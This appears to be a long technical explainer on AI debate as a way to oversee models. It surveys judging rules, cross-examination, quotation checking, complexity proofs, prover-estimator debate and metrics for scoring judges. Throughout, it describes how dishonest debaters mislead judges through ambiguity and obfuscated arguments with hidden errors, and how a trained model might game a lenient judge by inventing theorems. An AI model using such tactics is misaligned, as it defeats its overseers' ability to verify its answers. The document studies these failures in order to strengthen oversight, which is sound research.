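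A judge who too readily accepts claims that a question is unanswerable will teach the debaters to make them every time, and whoever runs the debates would notice this. Rejecting such claims too readily is harder to notice, because if Alice confidently answers a question that nobody can settle, and Bob cannot prove that it is unanswerable, her win looks like any other.

### Whether the judge should report an honest belief

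Abram Demski (2020) argues in *How should AI debate be judged?* that telling the judge to pick whichever side seems more likely to be right would train the debaters badly, although he regards this as the ideal rule.

His example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Take the list 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1, which adds up to 36. Bob says the total is 37, because the first four numbers make 18 and the last four make 19. Alice challenges the 19. Bob then has to break that down, and says that 7 and 4 make 11 and that 6 and 1 make 8. The judge can see that 6 and 1 make 7, and so catches Bob's error. Each challenge halves the part of the list in dispute, so a list of a thousand numbers would need about ten challenges.

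According to Demski, an honest judge would not teach debaters to argue like this. Early in training, both debaters make many mistakes, so one false sum from Bob is little evidence that Alice's total is right, and the judge would hardly reward her for finding it. A judge who distrusts both debaters also learns little when they split the list correctly, because most of the sums in the transcript are still too long to check.

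Late in training, when debaters choose their own answers, the first to speak can take the best one and leave the second with a worse one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater and discount the second's objections. The first debater then has no incentive to stay honest.

Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses. He rejected it because a debater can avoid losing by saying very little, for example by answering "37" and refusing to explain.

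Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2018 paper, replied to Demski with a rule that depends on how much time is left:

1. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
2. If there is time for N+1 more steps and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps, and gives the best answer on that assumption.
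3. If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement. Under the rules that OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, whoever wins this smaller debate wins the whole debate.

An unchallenged claim is more credible if the opponent had a chance to challenge it. Suppose Bob says that the last four numbers add up to 19, and there is time for two challenges. If Alice says nothing, the judge has some reason to believe Bob, because she could have shown that he was wrong. Her silence isn't evidence for his claim if he makes it in the last statement of the debate, when she can no longer reply. By the same rule, a debater who gives reasons that nobody challenges wins against one who refuses to give any.

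Christiano said that the assumption in the second step is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from making one. He said that how much the judge can infer from this is an open research question. Alice might also stay silent because Bob's argument is too large for her to find the error, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

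Demski also objected that debaters who know when the debate will end can save their indefensible claims for the last turn. He suggested ending it at a random moment, chosen so that the expected time remaining is always the same.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, defended the honest judge. She proposed training the debaters on human debates first, so they would not have to learn everything from wins and losses. She also imagined a yes-or-no question with one debater assigned to each side, where the judge cannot guess from the speaking order who is wrong. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces his concerns. It is therefore reasonable to ask the judge for an honest verdict in experiments with assigned sides, such as those of Michael and colleagues.

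### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the OpenAI experiments behind the third step of Christiano's rule. People debated tricky physics questions in front of judges who did not know the subject. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and kept returning to the strongest part of their case, so the researchers made each round focus on one disputed objection from the round before. A debater could also concede an objection, which then became part of that debater's own argument.

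Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague words. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together displace the same amount as before. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the claim about overflowing.

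In cross-examination, the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was just after making the claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to the latest objection. The honest debater can put the question to perhaps ten copies and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies say they meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim about overflowing. If they say they meant the ice and the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking. If the copies disagree, the judge can see the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

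Human debaters, unlike language models, are not easy to copy. Barnes and colleagues therefore suggest that when an answer surprises the questioner, the two debaters should go back to the earlier round, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

They found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not consider the problem solved. A debater might be so evasive that none of its answers is clear enough to use. They also think the game may have no equilibrium, because each debater must agree with its own copies but be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. The original case for debate relies on an equilibrium in which both sides are honest.

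The judge in these experiments was told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught lying should lose. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge favours complete honesty over any kind of lying. But they worry that such a judge might not reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, which would make honesty harder to learn.

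### Quotations checked against the source

Cross-examination cannot catch a debater who misreports a document the same way every time. When the evidence is in a text, a program can check quotations instead. Khan and colleagues had a program compare each quotation with the story and mark it as verified only if it matched exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

They then tested how quotations affected the accuracy of a language model judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could give only arguments. It was most accurate when they could give only quotations, because arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers still let the debaters use both in the main experiments, because this is more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

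Model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. A genuine quotation can also mislead if the debater leaves out the next sentence and the opponent doesn't find and supply it. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

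### One debate with two winners

An invented debate shows how these rules can conflict. A museum wants to know whether an undated letter was written before or after 1850. The debaters can read the letter and the local records, but the judge sees only verified quotations from these documents. The letter was in fact written in 1857.

Alice commits to "after" and Bob to "before". Alice quotes a line in which the writer meets the noon train at the village station, and a record showing that the railway reached the village in 1852. She adds that the paper came from a mill that opened in 1855.

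Bob ignores the train and attacks the claim about the mill. He asks an earlier copy of Alice whether "opened" means the mill first made paper that year. The copy says yes, so Alice can no longer claim she meant a new building. Bob then quotes the mill's register, which lists sales of paper from 1835. Alice has no reply, and Bob has nothing to say about the train. Neither expects to change the judge's mind, so the debate ends.

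A judge looking for the most useful true statement would choose Alice, because the train dates the letter and Bob's correction doesn't affect that evidence. A judge reporting an honest belief would also choose her. Bob could not have won by admitting ignorance either, because the letter can be dated from the train.

Under the one-flaw rule, Bob wins because he has shown that one of Alice's claims is false and she has not answered him. The verdict is wrong, even though Bob said nothing false about the mill and the judge followed the rule.

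If Alice had stated a confidence for each point and given the mill's date only as a guess, she could still have won. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, she loses if she contests Bob's objection, because the judge then decides the whole debate on the mill. If she concedes it, the judge can still decide for her because of the train.

The one-flaw rule might still be useful in training. After losing this debate, Alice has a reason to check the mill's date next time or leave it out. But the museum only wants to date its letter, so it would do better with a judge who honestly reports what they believe.

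## Arguments too large to check, and what proofs about debate guarantee

A judge following the one-flaw rule would date the museum's letter wrongly, which shows that the rule can fail. No number of examples can show that a rule always works, so several researchers have tried to prove that debates under certain rules reach the correct answer. They use computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Each proof applies to a real verdict only if its assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the question hold for that debate.

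### Completeness and soundness

Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes and Bob argues that it is no. A protocol is complete if Alice can win when the correct answer is yes, whatever Bob does. It is sound if Bob can stop her from winning when the correct answer is no, whatever she does. A judge who always said yes would make the protocol complete but not sound, and a judge who always said no would make it sound but not complete. Completeness prevents the judge from rejecting a correct answer (a false rejection), and soundness prevents the judge from endorsing a wrong one (a false acceptance).

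Even in a sound protocol, a false answer can win. Soundness means only that a good enough opponent could have defeated it.

Human judges make mistakes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a weaker definition in 2023. Alice must be able to win with some fixed probability above one half when she is right, and Bob must be able to hold her chances to some fixed probability below one half when she is wrong. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. If the right side wins two-thirds of the time, it will win a majority of 11 debates about 88% of the time. But this calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent, and a judge who misunderstands the subject may well make the same mistake in all 11.

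### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a debate between perfect players, judged in polynomial time, can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Polynomial time means the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists often use this as a rough definition of manageable work. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

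The proof builds up the debate one statement at a time. If Alice can make one statement, the judge can settle any question where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If Bob can reply, Alice wins when there is a statement x such that the judge sides with her for every reply y. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's decision. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". By a standard theorem, any question in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of exchanges.

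Their example of counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

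| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number, finds that it is 3 times 5, and decides for Bob. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count for every range Bob disputed, and he would have lost.

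As in Demski's example of the long sum, each challenge halves the range in dispute, so checking a count of the primes up to 2^100 takes 100 challenges. The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up each time and, at the end, test whether a single number is prime.

But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. For numbers up to 2^1000, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^500 steps, which no computer could finish. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

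### Too few rounds

Debaters who know everything can still fail to convince the judge if they run out of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this in a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a list of facts, and the correct answer is a number that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one true fact at a time. The judge starts with the right probability for every possible world, updates correctly on each fact and ends with an estimate of the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

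Suppose each debater can reveal ten facts. If the answer depends on only ten, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With eleven, the result can be as wrong as possible.

This happens when one side has more to prove than the other. Suppose the question is whether all 20 bolts in a crane are sound, and they are. Each debater has ten turns, and the judge starts by giving each bolt an even chance of being sound. The honest debater reveals ten sound bolts, and the opponent says nothing relevant. The judge still knows nothing about the other ten bolts, so the judge's probability that all 20 are sound is only about one in a thousand.

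On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of lamps in a building are on, and lamps are rarely on. Each lit lamp that a debater reveals reverses the judge's opinion, and the judge is confident every time. A dishonest debater can also stall by making a misleading point that takes one turn to state and five to answer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the result, which doesn't require an answer key. If the judge's final estimate is 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, even perfect debaters may give an answer that is 0.2 or more away from the truth. But a debate can pass this check and still be wrong, as in the crane example, where the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion whoever speaks first.

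The model gives better results when each fact is independent evidence. The speaking order then makes no difference, and the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 against Alice, both debaters use their strongest evidence first, and her latest fact doubled her odds. With two turns left, she can improve her odds by at most a factor of four, so she can't catch up. But real evidence often overlaps, as the owner's debt and the broken alarm did in the warehouse example.

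### Obfuscated arguments

Neither of these models accounts for debaters who can't find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that this was a serious problem in the OpenAI experiments with physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

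One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Computers can quickly test whether a number this size is prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Suppose Bob claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Alice has run the test, so she knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if she could reliably tell which, she could find the factors.

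Alice can only pick a half at random. Bob splits it again, she picks again, and the judge almost certainly ends up looking at a range that really contains no factors. This debate has the same form as the one about counting primes, but it fails because Alice cannot tell which half to dispute.

Alice can also present her own argument, a proof that the test works. Bob replies, as Alice just did to his argument, that one of the steps must be wrong but he can't say which.

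The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says that the other's contains an error somewhere. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of the 1,000 steps in Bob's argument is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. Alice could perhaps convince the judge that an error in her proof would be easy to find, whereas an error in Bob's would not. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they couldn't tell these arguments from honest ones. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument takes a strange route, but may be unable to justify this feeling to someone without that experience.

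They also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose Bob wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. He picks a statement that has about an even chance of being true and that Alice can't settle, such as that the steel came from a certain mill. He then makes two claims:

1. The steel came from that mill.
2. If the steel came from that mill, the bridge is safe.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of Bob's claims is false, but Alice can't tell which without knowing where the steel came from. Bob can defend each claim with two more, using another uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

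Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for the physics questions, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. For these questions, there is a complete proof of manageable length that the judge could check quickly with the help of random choices, so the debaters could simply write it out. This is much weaker than the PSPACE result, and it leaves out many things that experts know from experience but can't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

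### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate and show that the judge then has little to do. Alice writes out her entire reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice lists every study, records whether each has a clear methodological flaw, and combines the results. Whether a study is flawed is a human judgment, so she predicts what an expert would say. If she has wrongly excluded a study, Bob can point to it and the judge can check only that study.

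Bob can find a wrong step because he can check them all. He needs only slightly more computing power than the review required, even if Alice has unlimited power. The judge checks the same small number of steps however long the review is. This result proves the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but only for cases where Alice can write out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge, and where both debaters can predict those judgments.

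An argument that a person could check may be far too long to write. A model that has read millions of papers may recognise a bad study in a few steps, but justifying that judgement to a person might take as much text as the model learned from. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has about a million. If she explained only the step Bob disputed, she would write 2,000. But Bob would have to choose a step before seeing its explanation, and if he couldn't tell which was wrong, Alice could again hide an error.

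The 2024 post explores a possible remedy. In the RSA example, the honest debater could multiply two primes, show the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently said no, the honest debater could reveal the factor and show that the opponent claims to know things it doesn't. This only works if the honest debater can make up similar problems with known solutions, which for some problems is as hard as solving one.

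### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice explains only part of her argument, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

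Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more when the error is larger. In the last round, the judge's decision shows how large the error was. In earlier rounds, the rules compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probabilities he gives for its parts. If he says that a claim is almost certainly false but all its parts are almost certainly true, Alice can gain points from the contradiction.

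Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice then has to find a claim for which Bob's probability is badly wrong. If she picks one at random, it is probably true, and Bob's 90% estimate that it was true was only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about one point, so she gains very little by hiding it.

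For the soundness half of the guarantee, the paper proves that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average score using a certain multiple of her computing power. This multiple is practical only if Alice makes few claims at a time, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims, this factor alone is over a billion.

Completeness also requires an assumption the paper calls stability. An honest argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

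Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study adds up to at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. But in a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion worthless.

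Bob can therefore defeat a sound but unstable argument by doubting every part of it slightly. If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, she loses, even if both debaters know the answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer losing some true answers to accepting false ones, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true conclusion from a false one when the argument is unstable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

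A second theorem covers Alice's behavior after successful training, when Bob responds as well as he can to her strategy. She would answer more than 95% of questions correctly, provided that on nearly all questions she had a stable argument and knew whether each of its parts was true. If ρ is 4 and the debate breaks claims down through five levels, "nearly all" means that each condition can fail on at most about one question in 410,000. This seems very hard to confirm for a realistic set of questions.

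The soundness proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The construction in the proof needs access to the correct answers at every stage, which would take exponential computing power, so nobody could use it to build Bob. Developers would have to hope that training finds a strategy that is about as good.

Proofs can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

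### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge who checks only one step of a huge argument can still know enough to decide the debate. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly.

For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose answering a question takes about a million simple steps of calculation. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. His message takes 20 bits, because 20 binary digits are enough to number a million steps. The judge reads his message and three more bits, which are the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. These 23 bits are enough to decide the debate.

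But the judge can read so little only because Bob reads everything and shows the judge where to look. If Bob points to the wrong place, the judge sees a correct step and accepts a false answer. The paper assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

All these theorems concern what debaters could do if they already knew how to argue well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They also argue that a superhuman system's advantage will probably come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world.

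In one model of debate, the debaters know a set of possible judging rules but not which one the judge uses. They receive a new question in each round and learn only which answer the judge favoured. For some questions, debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a problem for debate, which is supposed to work because the debaters compete.

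Occasional errors by the judge can also lead to many wrong answers. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels need not cause many more than 50 extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debates where the number of wrong answers grows as a multiple of the number of wrong verdicts, and they can make that multiple as large as they like. If the multiple were 20, 50 wrong verdicts would lead to about 1,000 wrong answers. These are worst cases, and the results don't show how often real training would resemble them.

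### Applying a theorem to one verdict

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a computer program. Alice wrote the code, and Bob says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function line by line, and Bob objects to a line that uses a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version, and the judge looks up which version is running.

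If the judge finds that Alice is right about the version, the practitioner who ordered the debate knows that Bob's objection was mistaken. The practitioner still doesn't know whether the code works, because it may have a bug that Bob did not find.

The theorem about doubly-efficient debate would support a stronger conclusion only if Alice had justified every part of the code in steps that a person could check. She didn't, because the debate was meant to avoid that work. The practitioner would also need to know that Bob could check every step and was trying to win.

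Prover-estimator debate doesn't require a full justification, but its guarantee holds only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that they do not prove the judge can tell who is right on every question, so the theorem cannot show whether the verdict on this change is correct. If Alice lost, it would also be hard to tell whether the code had a bug or whether it worked and she lacked a stable argument for it.

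As Holland and colleagues warned, even a correct verdict does not control what else the judge comes to believe from the transcript.

A theorem can still help the practitioner decide what to investigate, and it can form one part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use). In this example, the practitioner most needs to know how often Bob finds a bug when there is one. No theorem gives that number, so someone has to measure it on programs whose bugs are already known.

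## Choosing the score and the baseline

An experimenter with an answer key and a set of verdicts still has to choose how to score the verdicts and what baseline to compare the score with. Either choice can change the conclusion. On some sets of questions, a judge who accepts every answer without reading it scores as well as one who examines each answer. A debate can also look successful only because the baseline was unusually poor.

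### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Judge A accepts all 100 answers. Judge B accepts 68 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Each verdict belongs to one of four groups:

| Verdict | Usual name | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | True positive (TP) | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (false acceptance) | False positive (FP) | 20 | 8 |
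| Rejects a wrong answer | True negative (TN) | 0 | 12 |
| Rejects a correct answer (false rejection) | False negative (FN) | 0 | 12 |

Judge accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by the number of verdicts, is 80% for both judges. But Judge A's 80% only reflects how often the AI system was right. If the system had got 30 answers right, Judge A would have scored 30%.

The two error rates show the difference. The false acceptance rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is 100% for Judge A and 40% for Judge B. The false rejection rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. It is 0% for Judge A and 15% for Judge B. The denominator matters because Judge B's eight false acceptances are 40% of the wrong answers but only 8% of all verdicts.

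Researchers often want a single number that a judge cannot earn by always giving the same verdict. One is macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores:

- F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Each F1 score is 1 if the judge makes no mistakes and 0 if the judge never identifies an answer of that kind. Judge A scores 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so A's macro-F1 is 0.44. Judge B scores 0.87 and 0.55, for a macro-F1 of 0.71. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct answers varied between their experiments, and because hearing only from the proposer made judges more inclined to agree with it.

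Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. For Judge B, it is (68 × 12 − 8 × 12) / √(76 × 80 × 20 × 24), or 720 / 1,708, which is 0.42. Judge A never rejects anything, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is scored as 0 by convention.

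Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their 2026 training experiment partly because it drops towards 0 if a proposer learns to get everything accepted or a critic learns to get everything rejected. Macro-F1, unlike MCC, has no fixed value for a judge who knows nothing. On these 100 answers, a judge who tossed a coin would average a macro-F1 of about 0.45, slightly more than Judge A.

Both scores still depend on the share of answers that are correct. If 95 of the 100 answers were correct, Judge B's MCC would fall from 0.42 to 0.26 and its macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.59, even with the same error rates. Experiments with very different shares of correct answers should therefore also report the two error rates. Estimating these rates reliably requires enough correct answers and enough wrong ones. With only 20 wrong answers, Judge B's 60% success at rejecting them is compatible with a true rate of about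 40% to 80%.

### False acceptances and training

Elasky and colleagues point out that if a developer uses verdicts as training rewards, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a third of a model's correct proofs, roughly at random. The model still earns rewards for the other two-thirds and can learn to write correct proofs, though more slowly. Now suppose the judge accepts any proof that cites an impressive theorem, even if the theorem does not exist. The model can earn a reward every time by inventing a theorem, which is easier than writing a correct proof. Training would make such proofs more common, so a false acceptance rate measured before training would understate the rate afterward.

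False rejections can also do lasting harm if they are concentrated on one kind of answer. A judge who rejects every proof by induction will teach the model to stop using induction.

Macro-F1 and MCC don't capture this difference, because both stay the same if FP and FN are swapped. Someone choosing a judge for training therefore has to check the false acceptance rate separately. A very low rate isn't enough, because a judge that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer. Training also requires the judge to reward correct answers more often than wrong ones. Judge B accepts 85% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so being correct raises the chance of a reward by 45 percentage points, while with Judge A it doesn't change the chance at all.

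### Judges who report probabilities

Some experiments ask the judge how likely an answer is to be correct. A judge is calibrated if these probabilities match the results, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct. A calibrated judge may still be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For example, if 80% of the answers are correct, a judge who says "80%" about every answer is perfectly calibrated.

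The Brier score measures both things at once. For each answer, the experimenter takes the difference between the judge's probability and the result (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if it was wrong) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| What the judge reports | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Judge A: 100% for every answer | 0.20 |
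| Judge A: 80% for every answer | 0.16 |
| Judge B: 100% for accepted answers, 0% for rejected ones | 0.20 |
| Judge B: 89% for accepted answers, 50% for rejected ones | 0.13 |

The last row uses the probabilities that fit Judge B's record. Of the 76 answers B accepted, 68 (89%) were correct. Of the 24 B rejected, 12 (50%) were correct, so B had no reason to lean either way on those, which the yes-or-no verdicts don't show.

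Judges cannot expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from claiming certainty. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for their human judges has the same property, but it becomes infinite if a judge gives the correct answer a probability of zero. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the Brier score, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

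One group can answer more questions correctly than another and still have a worse Brier score. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could talk to an AI model before giving their final answer, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both sides. Those who read the arguments got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who read the arguments had a worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329, so their stated probabilities were a poorer guide to the correct answers.

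### What to compare the score with

If judges reach the right answer in 75% of debates, that could be good or bad, depending on how often they would have been right without debate. Experimenters mostly use four baselines.

| Baseline | What the judge works from | What a comparison with debate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question, sometimes with the source text | Whether the debate adds to the judge's own ability |
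| Belief before the debate | The question, with the same judge answering twice | Whether the debate moved this judge towards the truth |
| Random consultancy | One argument, for the right answer half the time | Whether an opponent helps when the AI's choice of side reveals nothing |
| Open consultancy | One argument, for the answer the AI prefers | Whether an opponent improves on advice that may usually be right |

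**The judge alone.** When the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, the judge can be tested alone either without the text or with it. Kenton and colleagues ran both baselines in 2024. Without the text, the judge may be close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation will help. With the text, the judge has everything the debaters have, so comparing this score with the debate's score shows how much information the debate failed to pass on. Kenton and colleagues said it would be strong evidence for debate if debate clearly beat the judge without the text and even matched the judge with it.

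In a proposer-critic debate, the judge checks a solution, so asking the judge to solve the problem alone is not quite the right comparison. Elasky and colleagues therefore also had judges assess the proposer's solution without further argument. They then added the proposer's defence, and separately a critic. Comparing the results shows how much each part contributed.

With a low baseline and a ceiling, an experimenter can report the performance gap recovered, which is how far debate gets from one to the other:

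(debate score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the baseline was a model trained without a critic, which reached 72.6% accuracy. The ceiling was a model trained directly on the answer key, which reached 77.3%. Debate reached 74.7%, so it recovered 45% of the gap but improved accuracy by only about two percentage points, because the gap was small.

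One baseline is the judge's own belief before the debate. Comparing it with the same judge's belief afterward controls for what they already knew about the question, but not for the extra time they spent thinking. It also doesn't show whether the judge should have listened to the AI more or less.

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows why the choice of baseline matters. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The conversation seems to have helped a lot, but they would have done slightly better, scoring 75%, by copying the model's answers. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three, and participants knew that it was usually right.

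Even a judge who beats both the AI and their own unaided score may not have evaluated any arguments. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which would give a score of about 65 without help. The AI is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of those the judge doesn't know. If the judge answers the 30 and copies the AI on the rest, the judge scores 30 + 49, or 79. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this explains part of the success that Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022. When they reanalysed the exam questions from that experiment, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. The strategy stops being useful once the judge knows nothing that the AI doesn't.

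In **consultancy with a randomly assigned side**, a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from weighing the argument. Random assignment also means the consultant argues for the wrong answer as often as for the correct one. If the AI chose its own side and was right 90% of the time, only ten questions in a set of 100 would test whether judges notice a mistake.

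Random consultancy is easy to beat because in half the cases the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. Suppose a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 90% of the first group of cases and 30% of the second, which averages to 60%. In a debate, the same judge hears two persuasive arguments and can't accept both, so even a slight ability to tell which is better could produce a higher score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues liken beating random consultancy to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that random consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

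An experimenter can test whether the exchange between debaters helps the judge by comparing debate with a baseline in which the judge reads one argument for each answer, written separately and with no replies. If the judge does no better with debate, the exchange didn't help.

**Consultancy with a freely chosen side.** Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should use this version instead. He proposes setting the consultant's reward equal to the probability the judge assigns to the consultant's chosen answer. After training, the developer takes whichever answer the consultant picks.

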